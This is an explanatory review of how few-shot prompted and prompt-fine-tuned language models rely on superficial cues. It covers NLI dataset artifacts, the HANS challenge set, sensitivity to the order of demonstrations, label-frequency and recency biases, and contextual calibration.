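# Superficial Cues in Few-Shot Prompting of Large Language Models, 2021–2022

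## What is few-shot prompting, and why was it expected to avoid shortcuts?

Few-shot prompting gets a language model to perform a task by putting a few worked examples in its input, followed by a new case for it to complete. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change. The technique, also called in-context learning, became widely known in May 2020, when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. Until then, the standard way to adapt a language model to a task was fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters by training it further on labelled examples of the task, usually thousands of them.

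Many fine-tuned models were known to score well by relying on patterns that happened to accompany the right answer in the training data but had no bearing on why it was right. Prompting seemed likely to avoid this problem because a handful of examples contains few such patterns to pick up. In 2021 and 2022, several groups tested this and found that the accuracy of GPT-3 and similar models changed with the order of the examples and other details that should be irrelevant. Accuracy also often held steady when researchers corrupted the labels or other information that should matter a great deal.

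### How a prompt produces an answer

A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. GPT-3 has about 50,000 tokens to choose from. To classify something with such a model, one writes a text whose natural continuation is the answer. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, explain the method with a prompt for judging the sentiment of film reviews:

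| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative |
| Demonstration | Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive |
| New case | Input: Amazing. Sentiment: |

A demonstration is an example input paired with its label. The words "Input:" and "Sentiment:" belong to the template, the fixed text around the slots for inputs and labels. An opening instruction, if there is one, is also part of the template. "Positive" and "Negative" are the label words, and the model's answer comes from the probabilities it assigns to them.

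The prompt ends after the last "Sentiment:", and the model predicts the next token. Suppose it gives "Positive" a probability of 0.30 and "Negative" 0.10, with the other 0.60 spread over tokens that are not label words. The researcher ignores the 0.60 and rescales the rest, so "Positive" gets 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. That is more than half, so the review counts as positive. With more than two classes, the researcher picks the label word with the highest probability.

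The model may give "Positive" a high probability because the review is favourable, or because "Positive" is a likely next word in a text that looks like this one, regardless of the review. Many of the problems with prompting arise because the probability alone doesn't distinguish between these two reasons.

Zero-shot prompts contain only the template and the new case, without demonstrations. For few-shot prompting, Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit into GPT-3's input of 2,048 tokens.

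Prompt-based fine-tuning differs from prompting with demonstrations because it changes the model's parameters. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, used RoBERTa-large, a model that fills in blanks in a text. They put a blank between two sentences and had the model fill it with "yes", "maybe" or "no". Doing this without further training is zero-shot prompting. They then fine-tuned the model on between 16 and 512 examples per label, each written in the same form. The input for a new case contains no demonstrations, so whatever the model learned from the examples is stored in its parameters, as with any other fine-tuning.

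The literature is often careless about distinguishing few-shot prompting from prompt-based fine-tuning. In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) use "few-shot prompt-based models" to mean copies of RoBERTa-large that they fine-tuned, using 16 examples per label in their sentence-pair experiments. They also cite the GPT-3 paper as evidence that prompt-based fine-tuning works, although its few-shot experiments did not update GPT-3's parameters. Their findings therefore concern a fine-tuned model with 355 million parameters, about five hundred times smaller than GPT-3. Several of the best-known results on shortcuts in "prompting" also come from fine-tuned models.

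### Dataset artifacts and challenge sets

Most of the evidence on shortcuts comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Utama and colleagues give the standard example, in which a fine-tuned model predicts that "the cat chased the mouse" entails "the mouse chased the cat". The two sentences contain the same words, and because such overlap usually accompanies entailment in the training data, the model has learned to rely on it rather than on who chased whom.

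Word overlap is here a superficial cue, a feature that affects or predicts the answer without bearing on whether the answer is right. A dataset artifact is a superficial cue that gives away labels because of how people built the dataset. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, traced how such artifacts arise in two large NLI datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI). The datasets' builders showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write three sentences: one that must be true (an entailment), one that might be true, and one that cannot be true (a contradiction). People who write thousands of these develop habits. They negate something to write a contradiction. They add a purpose to write a sentence that might be true, such as saying that a woman who sells bamboo sticks does it to provide for her family. They make the premise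 vaguer to write an entailment, such as by replacing "dogs" with "animals".

These habits are strong enough to predict labels from. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses without the premises, which should have made the task impossible. It got 67% on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label gets about 34%, and about 53% on MNLI. The datasets are skewed so that "nobody" and "never" appear mostly in contradictions, though this doesn't make any single example wrong.

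The overlap cue probably has a similar origin. Some workers seem to have written entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses.

A model that relies on such a cue will look competent on any test drawn from the same dataset, because the cue works there too. A challenge set is a collection of test items built so that the cue leads to the wrong answer. The one that matters most for this subject is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. It targets three rules of thumb, each a narrower case of the one before:

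| Rule of thumb | The model assumes that a premise entails | Item on which the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made of its words | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause within it | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

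McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 such pairs from templates, 10,000 for each rule. Each rule gives the right answer for half of its pairs and the wrong answer for the other half, so a model that follows the rules scores near 100% on one half and near 0% on the other. They trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, then one of the best available. All four did well on MNLI's own test and nearly always got the HANS pairs right where the rule gives the right answer. Where the rule gives the wrong answer, most accuracies were under 10%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object, as in the cat and mouse example. A model that merely found these sentences hard would guess and be right about half the time, so a score this far below chance suggests that BERT was following the rule.

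The same paper looked for the cause in the training data. MNLI's training set has 2,158 examples in which word overlap goes with entailment and only 261 in which it does not. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model can handle them with a second shortcut based on negation. BERT could therefore do well in training without working out who did what to whom.

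Fine-tuning larger, newer models has not eliminated the problem. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) describes HANS as still hard after fine-tuning, and its baseline fine-tuned models predicted entailment for 94.7% of the items, although only half are entailments.

### The argument in the GPT-3 paper

Brown and colleagues had these findings in mind when they argued against fine-tuning. They gave three reasons. First, every new task needs a new labelled dataset. Second, people can manage a new task with just an instruction or a couple of examples. Third, a fine-tuned model may learn shortcuts. They wrote that the potential to exploit spurious correlations grows "with the expressiveness of the model and the narrowness of the training distribution".

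Expressiveness matters because a larger model can represent more patterns, including accidental ones. Narrowness matters because examples from a single source share its accidental patterns, and the training data contains no counterexamples. The usual method at the time took both to an extreme by making the model very large, so that it could absorb a great deal of text, and then fitting it to a very narrow range of language. Brown and colleagues cite McCoy and colleagues for the poor generalisation that can follow, and Gururangan and colleagues for the suspicion that a human-level benchmark score may exaggerate how well a model does the underlying task.

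"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, credits few-shot prompting with "reduced potential to learn an overly narrow distribution" from a large fine-tuning dataset. It also lists avoiding spurious correlations as an advantage of zero-shot prompting, unless those correlations are very widespread in the pre-training data. These claims are more modest than later retellings suggest. The paper reports no results on HANS, and it found GPT-3 weak at tasks that involve comparing two sentences, the kind of task where researchers had found most of the artifacts. It gave a reason to expect that prompting would avoid shortcuts but left testing this to others.

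There was still a decent reason to expect few-shot prompting to avoid shortcuts. MNLI has roughly 393,000 training pairs, and the overlap examples that McCoy and colleagues counted make up about six in every thousand. Thirty-two demonstrations drawn at random would usually include none of them, let alone enough to show that overlap goes with entailment eight times out of nine. Fine-tuning goes through all the overlap examples repeatedly and adjusts the model's parameters each time.

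Kavumba and colleagues give a different reason for the same hope, which applies to prompt-based fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning adds a new output layer whose parameters start at random and need a lot of data to become useful, which increases the model's exposure to artifacts. Prompting reuses the model's existing output layer, so a few examples suffice and the model has less exposure to artifacts. They set out to test this expectation, and the results from their fine-tuned models did not support it.

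Both versions have a weakness, because a few examples provide little evidence either for or against a shortcut. The two demonstrations in the film-review prompt fit the rule "favourable reviews are positive" and the rule "reviews that contain the word *film* are positive" equally well. If the model settles on the sensible rule, the reason must lie in the model rather than in the demonstrations. The argument about narrow datasets also does not address the prompt's own surface features, such as the order of its demonstrations or the choice of label words.

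Later work supports the idea that models generalise better from prompts than from fine-tuning, but gives less support to the hope that prompting avoids shortcuts. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) gave models the same new information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and found that the prompted models could generalise from it more flexibly, with some exceptions in which fine-tuning did well. Those experiments tested what models can infer from new facts, not whether they rely on artifacts. Shortcuts remain a concern in fine-tuning. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted spurious correlations in training data for large language models, compared three methods of further training, and found that none was the most robust across all tasks.

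### Two tests, and what they can show

Most experiments from 2021 and 2022 took one of two forms. Researchers either altered something that should not matter, to see whether accuracy changed (an irrelevant-change test), or damaged something that should matter, to see whether accuracy fell (a corruption test).

Reordering the demonstrations is an irrelevant change. When Zhao and colleagues did this with four film-review demonstrations and a GPT-3 model of 2.7 billion parameters, accuracy ranged from 54% to 93%. Since nothing else differed, the order must have affected the answers. It does not follow that the model could not tell a good review from a bad one. In one of their prompts the model leaned so heavily towards "Positive" that it passed many bad reviews as good. Yet when they moved the cut-off for calling a review positive from 0.50 to 0.68, 94% of the answers came out right. The model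 had been ranking the reviews sensibly all along, on a scale that the prompt had shifted. (They picked that cut-off with the correct answers in hand, so 94% is the best case.)

Steady accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because it reflects only the changes that researchers tested. Average accuracy can also stay the same while some answers go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

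In an early corruption test, Gururangan and colleagues removed the premise. Accuracy should have dropped to about a third but stayed at 67%, which shows that a classifier can reach that score without doing the task. It does not show whether models that are given the premise ignore it, so they also split the test items by whether the premise-blind classifier had solved them. Three full NLI models did far worse on the items it had missed. This is good evidence that the models rely on artifacts, but not quite proof, because those items may also be harder for reasons unrelated to artifacts.

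Corrupting a test item rarely removes all of its meaning. Kavumba and colleagues shuffled the words inside the answer choices of COPA, a test in which the model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event. RoBERTa still chose correctly 78% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and they took this as a sign of superficial cues. But one of their items asks why a host cancelled a party, and the scrambled answers still contain "worried", "catch", "certain" and "flu". A person could make a reasonable guess from the meanings of those words, without relying on a superficial cue.

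Prompting results are also hard to interpret because, as Brown and colleagues acknowledged, it is unclear whether GPT-3 learns a task from its demonstrations or only recognises one from its training. If wrong labels don't reduce accuracy, the model may have identified the task from the rest of the prompt. This would show what the demonstrations contribute, but very little about whether the model understands the task. A fall in accuracy is ambiguous too, because a garbled prompt is unlike most of the text the model was trained on, and that alone could reduce accuracy.

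Challenge sets such as HANS avoid some of these problems. They keep the cue but change the meaning, using ordinary English sentences, so a model that follows the cue answers incorrectly. However, each set tests only the cues its builders thought of. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, a 2024 evaluation, GPT-4 without demonstrations scored 96.7% and 100% on the two groups of word-overlap items, and 54.3% on items built around negation.

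## How much did the order of the examples matter?

Four examples can be arranged in a prompt in 24 different orders. A model that uses the examples to work out the task should do about equally well with each order, since the examples and their labels stay the same. Zhao and colleagues tested this on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. They drew ten sets of four examples, kept the template fixed, and measured accuracy for every order of every set. Accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4%, and the top of that range was close to the best systems of the time. Changing the order could affect accuracy as much as changing the examples, or even more.

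Order affected the score even with only two demonstrations. The model scored 88.5% when a negative remark about a Disney sequel came before praise for an independent film, and 51.3% when the two were swapped. Order can matter because these models process text from left to right, so a demonstration's internal representation depends on what comes before it.

All these figures come from the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which is about 1/65 the size of the full 175-billion-parameter model. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) write in *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* that changing the order can take a model from state-of-the-art predictions to random guesses, but they do not say which model.

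Zhao and colleagues tested the 175-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy also varied, but their tests don't isolate the effect of order. They drew five random sets of examples and put each in one arbitrary order. With four examples per set, the standard deviation of accuracy (how far results typically lie from their average) was 3.3 percentage points on SST-2 and 19.4 on CB, a small NLI dataset. The sets also differed in how many examples they had of each label, so order could explain a lot of this variation or very little.

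### Larger models

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, did vary the order of the examples on the full-sized, 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They tested two sizes of GPT-3 and four sizes of its predecessor, GPT-2, on eleven classification tasks, mostly with four examples per prompt. For each task, they ran most of the models on five sets of examples in 24 orders each, or 120 prompts, and scored each prompt on 256 test items. Running that many queries on the full-sized model cost too much, so its main results come from two sets in 12 orders each.

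The table gives their results on SST-2 and on Subj, a dataset for classifying sentences as subjective or objective. The standard deviation is in brackets. "Best four" is the average accuracy of the four best orders, which the researchers picked using the correct answers.

| Model (parameters) | SST-2, all orders | SST-2, best four | Subj, all orders | Subj, best four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | 58.9 (7.8) | 73.5 | 52.1 (0.7) | 55.2 |
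| GPT-2 (0.3 billion) | 61.0 (13.2) | 85.5 | 54.4 (7.9) | 79.4 |
| GPT-2 (0.8 billion) | 74.5 (10.3) | 88.9 | 56.4 (9.1) | 76.6 |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | 66.8 (10.8) | 86.1 | 59.7 (10.4) | 79.9 |
| GPT-3 (2.7 billion) | 78.0 (10.7) | 89.8 | 49.1 (2.9) | 60.3 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 93.9 (0.6) | 94.7 | 71.2 (7.3) | 81.1 |

On SST-2, sensitivity to order nearly disappeared in the largest model, where the deviation of 0.6 points on 256 reviews amounts to one or two reviews. On three other tasks of judging whether a text is favourable, the deviation fell from between 10 and 13 points in the 2.7-billion-parameter model to 1.5 or less in the largest. The best-known result about order therefore comes from a kind of task on which the full-sized GPT-3 was barely sensitive to it.

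On Subj, the 175-billion-parameter model averaged 71.2% with a deviation of 7.3, and on CB it averaged 75.1% with a deviation of 5.1. On the other nine tasks the deviation was below 3. It isn't clear why the deviation was larger on Subj and CB. The model was no better at RTE, an NLI dataset like CB, where it averaged 70.8% with a deviation of only 2.8.

The deviations cover different example sets as well as different orders, so the 7.3 may not all come from order. The "best four" column is closer to a pure order effect because it compares orders of the same examples. On Subj, the best four of the 12 orders averaged 81.1%, so the other eight averaged about 66%. Some of that gap must be luck, since choosing the best orders after seeing their scores inflates their average, and two example sets are too few to support a firm conclusion.

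A small deviation can also mean that a model cannot do the task at all. The smallest GPT-2 had a deviation of only 0.7 on Subj because it was close to guessing whatever the order. The 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 was also close to guessing, which is why the largest model appears more sensitive to order on Subj than this much smaller one.

For several of the smaller models, order made the difference between near-chance and near-state-of-the-art accuracy on sentiment, but these results don't support that claim for the 175-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on SST-2 stayed near 94%. On Subj its better orders reached about 81%, while a model fine-tuned on the full training set got 97%. Lu and colleagues were right that the largest model of the day remained sensitive to order on some tasks. A gap of perhaps 15 points between orders matters a great deal to someone who has to pick one prompt,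 though it is much smaller than the gap people usually quote.

Fine-tuning with plenty of data gave steadier results. Lu and colleagues cite evidence that a fine-tuned model's test accuracy typically varies across random starting points with a standard deviation of less than one point. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on only a few examples can also be unstable.

### Whether a good order works for other models

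An order that worked well with one model could work badly with another, so people could not reliably reuse a good order. Lu and colleagues tested this with four SST-2 examples, two positive and two negative. They ranked the 24 possible orders by accuracy for each model and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 was 0.05. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down.

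The GPT-2 result is the more convincing of the two. Accuracy varied widely across orders in both of those models, so there were real differences that could have carried over, but they did not. The correlation of 0.05 is harder to interpret. On SST-2, the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy barely changed with the order, so its ranking of the orders depends on a few reviews. A ranking that is mostly noise will show little correlation with any other, even if the two models do slightly better with the same orders.

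They also compared the sequences of labels, ignoring which review had which label. Two positives and two negatives can be arranged in six sequences, and no sequence was reliably good across models. The correlations are very rough, though, because there were only six sequences to rank.

With most of the failing prompts, the model gave nearly all the test items the same label. Half the reviews in SST-2 are positive, so a model that calls everything positive scores about 50%. Such a model may still rank the reviews sensibly, as the smaller GPT-3 did before Zhao and colleagues moved its cut-off. Contextual calibration, which corrects the answer probabilities using the model's answer to an empty input, raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-2 considerably, but accuracy still varied a lot between orders.

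### More demonstrations

Lu and colleagues found that adding demonstrations made GPT-2 models more accurate, but the spread in accuracy across orders stayed high and sometimes grew, even though each demonstration was a smaller part of the prompt. They concluded that sensitivity to order was probably a fundamental problem of few-shot prompting, however many examples the prompt contained. The GPT-2 models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so they were limited evidence for such a broad claim.

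Later results with longer prompts contradict it, at least for classification. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) tested prompts with up to thousands of demonstrations, using newer models that accept much longer inputs. Randomly shuffling the demonstrations mattered less in long prompts than in short ones. Order still had some effect, however, since grouping the examples by label reduced accuracy.

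The effect of order is less clear when the demonstrations contain worked reasoning, such as step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried five random orders of the same demonstrations and measured how much the results varied. The variation stayed low for classification, but they report that it grew for reasoning tasks as they added demonstrations.

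Their own repeat with fresh demonstrations supports this only in part. For Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, the deviation on geometry problems rose from 0.8 points with 16 demonstrations to 1.6 with 90. For the newer Qwen3-14B on number theory, it barely changed, from 0.9 with 16 demonstrations to 0.8 with 128. Llama-3.1-8B was much less stable on geometry, with deviations between 3.6 and 8.1 and no steady trend. Five orders give only a rough estimate of a deviation, so small changes in these figures may be due to chance.

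When Chung and colleagues replaced the dataset's solutions with ones that the Llama model had written itself, the deviation fell to between 0.7 and 1.6. The model and the type of problem were the same, so the effect of order seems to depend partly on the examples themselves.

### Order compared with the choice of examples

Researchers disagreed from the start about how much order mattered. Lu and colleagues note that Jiachang Liu and colleagues, also in 2021, had found that it made little or no difference. Liu's group searched a large training set for the examples most similar to each test item, whereas Lu's group used the same few random examples for every item. Perhaps order matters less when the examples closely resemble the test item.

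*On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) casts doubt on the effect of order even for random examples. A prompt's results depend on several arbitrary choices, including the examples, their order and the template, and researchers can easily mistake the effect of one for that of another. The study varied one choice at a time while controlling for the others. Under these conditions, few-shot prompting was not consistently sensitive to order. How much order mattered depended on the number of classes, the number of examples per class and the prompt format.

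This does not invalidate the results of Zhao and colleagues, who changed only the order within each example set. It is still unclear how typical such large effects are.

*Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) compared the effect of example order with the effect of example choice. It tested each of 15 models on each of seven datasets, using ten sets of examples in ten orders each, and measured accuracy on 500 test items for every combination of set and order. Differences in accuracy between orders of the same set show the effect of order, while differences between sets in the same order show the effect of the choice of examples.

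Sets of different examples have no obvious shared order, so Li and colleagues sorted each set in a standard way (for classification tasks, by label and then alphabetically) and then applied the same ten shuffles to every set.

Averaged over all models and datasets, the standard deviation was 1.97 points for order and 2.25 for choice of examples, so choice mattered about 14% more. The difference was around 9% for classification and 46% for the mathematics datasets. Li and colleagues conclude that order deserves as much attention as selection.

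The grid supports a slightly weaker conclusion. In a hypothetical grid with two example sets and two orders, set A scores 60% in the first order and 64% in the second, while set B scores 64% in the first and 60% in the second. Changing either the order or the set changes accuracy by four points, so order and choice look equally important. Yet both sets and both orders average 62%. All of the variation comes from how particular examples fit particular orders, and the method counts it toward both order and choice. This could partly explain the near-tie that Li and colleagues found.

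The design may also understate the effect of selection in classification. The prompts had room for two examples per label. If every set had exactly two, the standard sorting would make a given shuffle produce the same sequence of labels for every set. The label sequence would then change only with the order, not with the choice of examples.

Order also had some large effects that the averages don't show. Li and colleagues tried 128 orders with Llama-3.1-8B on DBPedia, where the model sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. Accuracy averaged 32.6% across the orders and reached 64.3% with the best one. Both figures are averages over ten example sets, so one unlucky set cannot explain the difference. A better order could still nearly double the accuracy of a model four years newer than GPT-3's 2.7-billion-parameter version and about three times its size.

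Reordering the examples affected larger models less in four of the five families that Li and colleagues tested at more than one size. In the Qwen2.5 family, for instance, the deviation due to order fell from 2.2 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.2 at 7 billion. Llama was the exception, mainly because of the 8-billion-parameter model's results on DBPedia and on a dataset of locations in news articles.

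The abstract mentions GPT-5, but the experiments used only GPT-5-nano, a smaller version. Changing the order of the examples produced an average deviation of 2.3 points, and order affected the model more than the choice of examples did. Most of the deviation came from two topic-sorting datasets, DBPedia (6.1 points) and AG News (3.8). On four of the other five datasets, it was around 1 point. The text calls GPT-5-nano the most order-sensitive model, but the paper's results show higher average deviations for three others.

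Li and colleagues also tested whether the best order for one mathematics dataset would help on another, and found that it did no better than an average order. This provides little evidence about order itself, because they had sorted the examples alphabetically before shuffling them. "The best order" therefore amounts to an instruction such as "put the alphabetically third problem first", and there is no reason for that to help with a different set of problems.

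### Models in 2026

In the most detailed recent test, Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave small open models twelve demonstrations with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", and measured how strongly the models favoured the correct label over the wrong one. Shuffling the demonstrations made no difference on average, but for half of the prompts it changed the odds between the two labels by a factor of more than 2.7. A shift of that size can change which label a model favours only when its preference was weak.

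They traced this to two groups of components inside the model. One group looks up the labels of demonstrations that resemble the new case and gives more weight to the later ones. The other works against the most recent label, and the two roughly cancel out. An average over many prompts can therefore make a model look unaffected by order even when individual answers depend on it.

*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) left order out of its analysis because shuffling the examples had only a small effect on its text-classification and regression tasks. Across orderings, the standard deviation of the model's loss, a measure of its error, was about 11% of the average. The researchers expected order to matter more for worked mathematical reasoning.

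Other recent experiments reorder different parts of the input. In *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), 21 models answered multiple-choice questions about a passage, and accuracy was on average 14.7 points higher when the passage came before the question and options than after. Training models to follow instructions barely reduced the gap, which was 14.7 points without such training and 14.1 with it. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) covers newer models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had to find the most common label among 2,000 items. Accuracy depended on how the items were arranged, and changing the instructions had mixed results. Both results suggest that sensitivity to order in general has persisted since GPT-3, though neither shows how these models respond to reordered demonstrations.

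No published experiment appears to have shuffled the demonstrations for the leading models of 2026. Li and colleagues left out the full-sized GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude models because of cost. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), a study of few-shot prompting for NLI, acknowledges that order affects performance but treats it as out of scope.

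## Why did models favour certain answers?

With a badly ordered prompt, a model usually gave nearly every test item the same label. Zhao and colleagues traced this to three biases in GPT-3. It favoured answers that occurred often in the prompt (majority label bias), answers that occurred near the end of the prompt (recency bias), and words that were common in its training text (common token bias). All three are superficial cues because they change the probability of a label word regardless of the test item's content. This suggests that researchers can correct for them by giving the model an input with no content, seeing which answer it prefers, and adjusting its other answers accordingly.

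### Frequent and recent labels

Zhao and colleagues prompted the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 with four labelled film reviews, using each of the 16 possible sequences of positive and negative labels. An accurate model would answer "Positive" for about half of the test reviews. When one label outnumbered the other in the prompt, the model usually favoured it heavily. When the prompt had two of each label but ended with two negative reviews, the model strongly favoured "Negative".

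The two biases can also favour opposite answers. With three positive reviews followed by one negative, nearly 90% of the answers were "Negative", so the last label outweighed the three before it. This result comes from one size of GPT-3 on one dataset, and the label sequences that worked well for one model often did not work well for another.

Majority label bias may also explain why a single demonstration was sometimes worse than none. On DBPedia, which has 14 categories, the same GPT-3 model scored 36.0% with no demonstrations and 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues found that the model often repeated the label of the one demonstration, which is wrong for 13 out of 14 entries. The label of a lone demonstration is both the most frequent and the most recent, so this result can't separate majority label bias from recency bias.

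The full-sized GPT-3's accuracy on DBPedia, by contrast, rose from 22.0% to 79.3% with one demonstration. A first demonstration lowered the smaller model's average accuracy on four of the study's six classification datasets, but did not lower the larger model's on any of them.

Both biases also appeared when the model could answer with any word. LAMA is a test of factual knowledge in which the model completes sentences such as "Obama was born in". With four demonstrations, 50.2% of the smaller model's answers repeated an answer from the prompt, although this was correct for only 24.7% of the items. The repetition also depended on position:

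| Position of the demonstration | Model repeats its answer | Its answer is correct | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.7% | 12.2% | 8.5 |
| Second | 19.8% | 11.5% | 8.3 |
| Third | 29.9% | 15.6% | 14.3 |
| Fourth | 26.8% | 10.7% | 16.1 |

The model gave the last demonstration's answer 2.5 times as often as it should have, and the first demonstration's answer 1.7 times as often. The percentages for the four positions add up to about twice the overall rates, perhaps because the same answer often appeared in more than one demonstration. A single prediction would then count at several positions, blurring the differences between them.

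Some of this repetition may be reasonable guessing when a model hasn't learned where someone was born, because one of the places in the prompt is correct about a quarter of the time. The models' preference for later answers over earlier ones is better evidence of bias, because an answer's position in the prompt doesn't make it a better guess.

### Common words

Common token bias can occur without demonstrations. On LAMA, GPT-3 often predicted a common name such as "America" when the right answer was a rarer one. On DBPedia, without demonstrations, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", even though the test set had equal numbers of each category.

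Zhao and colleagues compared how often GPT-3 predicted each of the 14 DBPedia labels with how common the label word is on the web, and found a correlation of 0.67. That fits their explanation, but with only 14 words, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.9. Common words also tend to have broader meanings than rare ones, and the comparison does not separate the effects of frequency and meaning.

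Two people who set up the same task with different label words may therefore get different results from the same model, even if both choices are sensible.

### Where the biases could come from inside the model

Zhao and colleagues could only observe GPT-3's output probabilities, so they described the biases without showing what inside the model produces them. Attention, which lets these models use earlier tokens to predict the next one, could help explain the first two biases. Suppose that each demonstration adds weight to its own label, and adds more if it resembles the new case or comes late in the prompt. Labels that appear more often or nearer the end would then receive more weight. If three positive demonstrations had a weight of 1 each and a final negative one had a weight of 4, "Negative" would lead 4 to 3.

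Even a small lead in probability could produce a figure like 90%, because the figure counts answers. If the model was nearly undecided about many of them, a small shift in probability can change them all. Part of the lead could also come from a preference for the word "Negative" that the model learned in training.

The circuit that Gao and Gao found in small open models in 2026 works partly like this, but it also has components that counteract the bias towards the most recent label. If GPT-3 had a similar circuit, its strong recency bias would suggest that those components were weaker or missing. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this, because the model's parameters were not public.

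Gao and Gao also used invented labels, which leave out most of what a model has learned about real label words. The circuit therefore provides little evidence about common token bias, which presumably comes from training. A model trained to predict text learns to give common words a higher probability, which is usually right when continuing ordinary text.

### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues noticed that the biases mostly shifted all of a model's probabilities in the same direction. This is why moving the cut-off for "Positive" had worked so well with one of their prompts, but they had needed the correct answers to find the right cut-off. Contextual calibration estimates the shift without those answers.

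Let p be the list of probabilities that the model gives the label words, rescaled to add up to 1. Zhao and colleagues considered corrections of the form

q = softmax(Wp + b),

where W multiplies each probability by its own factor and b adds a constant to each. The softmax function turns the results into positive numbers that add up to 1, and keeps them in the same order. To set W and b, they required that an input with no content, such as "N/A", should make every label equally likely.

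Let c be the probability the model gives a label on the "N/A" input. If b is zero and each label's factor is 1/c, every label scores c/c = 1 on "N/A". For a real input, the corrected answer is the label with the highest p/c, where p is the probability the model gives that label on that input.

In the earlier prompt with two film reviews, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8% and "Negative" 38.2% when the new case was "N/A". If it gave a real review 60% "Positive" and 40% "Negative", the review would count as positive without calibration. Calibration divides each probability by the one for "N/A", so "Positive" would score 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 and "Negative" would score 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05. The review would then count as negative, because the model gave "Positive" a lower probability for it than for "N/A".

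With two labels, calibration only moves the cut-off and doesn't change how the model ranks the reviews. The ratio for "Positive" is higher exactly when p is greater than c, so in this prompt the cut-off moves from 0.50 to 0.618.

Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a blank. They chose this combination because it worked best on AG News, then used it everywhere. The AG News result therefore benefited slightly from labelled data, and the other datasets are a fairer test. The gain varied with the input. With one demonstration, accuracy on SST-2 film reviews rose from 66.5% to 74.2% with "N/A", 69.1% with the word "the", and 79.3% with a string of random letters.

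The table shows their results with four demonstrations. Each figure is the average over five random example sets, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Dataset | 2.7 billion, before | 2.7 billion, after | 175 billion, before | 175 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topic) | 43.3 (8.3) | 71.1 (8.5) | 61.0 (10.9) | 85.9 (1.3) |
| TREC (type of question) | 25.8 (11.5) | 38.6 (13.2) | 60.2 (7.6) | 69.7 (1.4) |
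| CB (NLI) | 43.5 (11.9) | 54.2 (4.7) | 45.2 (19.4) | 60.7 (6.7) |
| RTE (NLI) | 44.0 (1.4) | 54.5 (4.7) | 58.7 (11.9) | 60.4 (8.1) |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 59.1 (10.2) | 79.9 (7.8) | 93.6 (3.3) | 94.3 (1.0) |
| DBPedia (topic) | 61.0 (12.8) | 66.0 (7.5) | 84.6 (5.8) | 86.9 (4.0) |

Calibration raised accuracy by an average of 14.6 points for the smaller model and 9.1 for the larger, a large gain for a correction that needs no training and only a few extra queries. It also made accuracy less variable on all six datasets for the larger model, but on only three for the smaller.

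Some gains with one demonstration or none were larger still. Without demonstrations, the full-sized GPT-3 went from 22.0% to 59.7% on DBPedia, a gain of 37.7 points, more than the "up to 30.0%" in the paper's abstract. The score of 22.0% is therefore a poor measure of how well the model could tell the categories apart.

Calibration helped much less with factual questions. With four demonstrations, the smaller model's accuracy on LAMA rose only from 35.8% to 37.4%, even though half of its answers had been repeats. The correction may have left most of the repetition in place. Or the model may have repeated answers mostly when it didn't know the right one, so discouraging repetition would only replace one wrong answer with another.

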